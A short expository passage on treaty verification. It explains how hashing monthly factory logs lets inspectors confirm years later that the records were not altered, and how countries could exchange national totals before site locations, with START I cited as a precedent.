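Each country could let the other check its factory logs later without showing them now. A factory could calculate a hash of each month's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send only the code abroad, which would reveal nothing about production. If inspectors gained access in 2030, they could recalculate the code and see whether the logs were the same ones the factory had in 2027. A match wouldn't prove that the original entries were true, but any falsification would have had to happen years earlier, before the factory knew which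 other records inspectors would compare the logs with.

Both governments might object that a full list of sites would also be a list of targets. They could exchange national totals first and keep locations secret until inspections began. The United States and the Soviet Union handled a similar problem in the 1991 START I treaty by exchanging the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.
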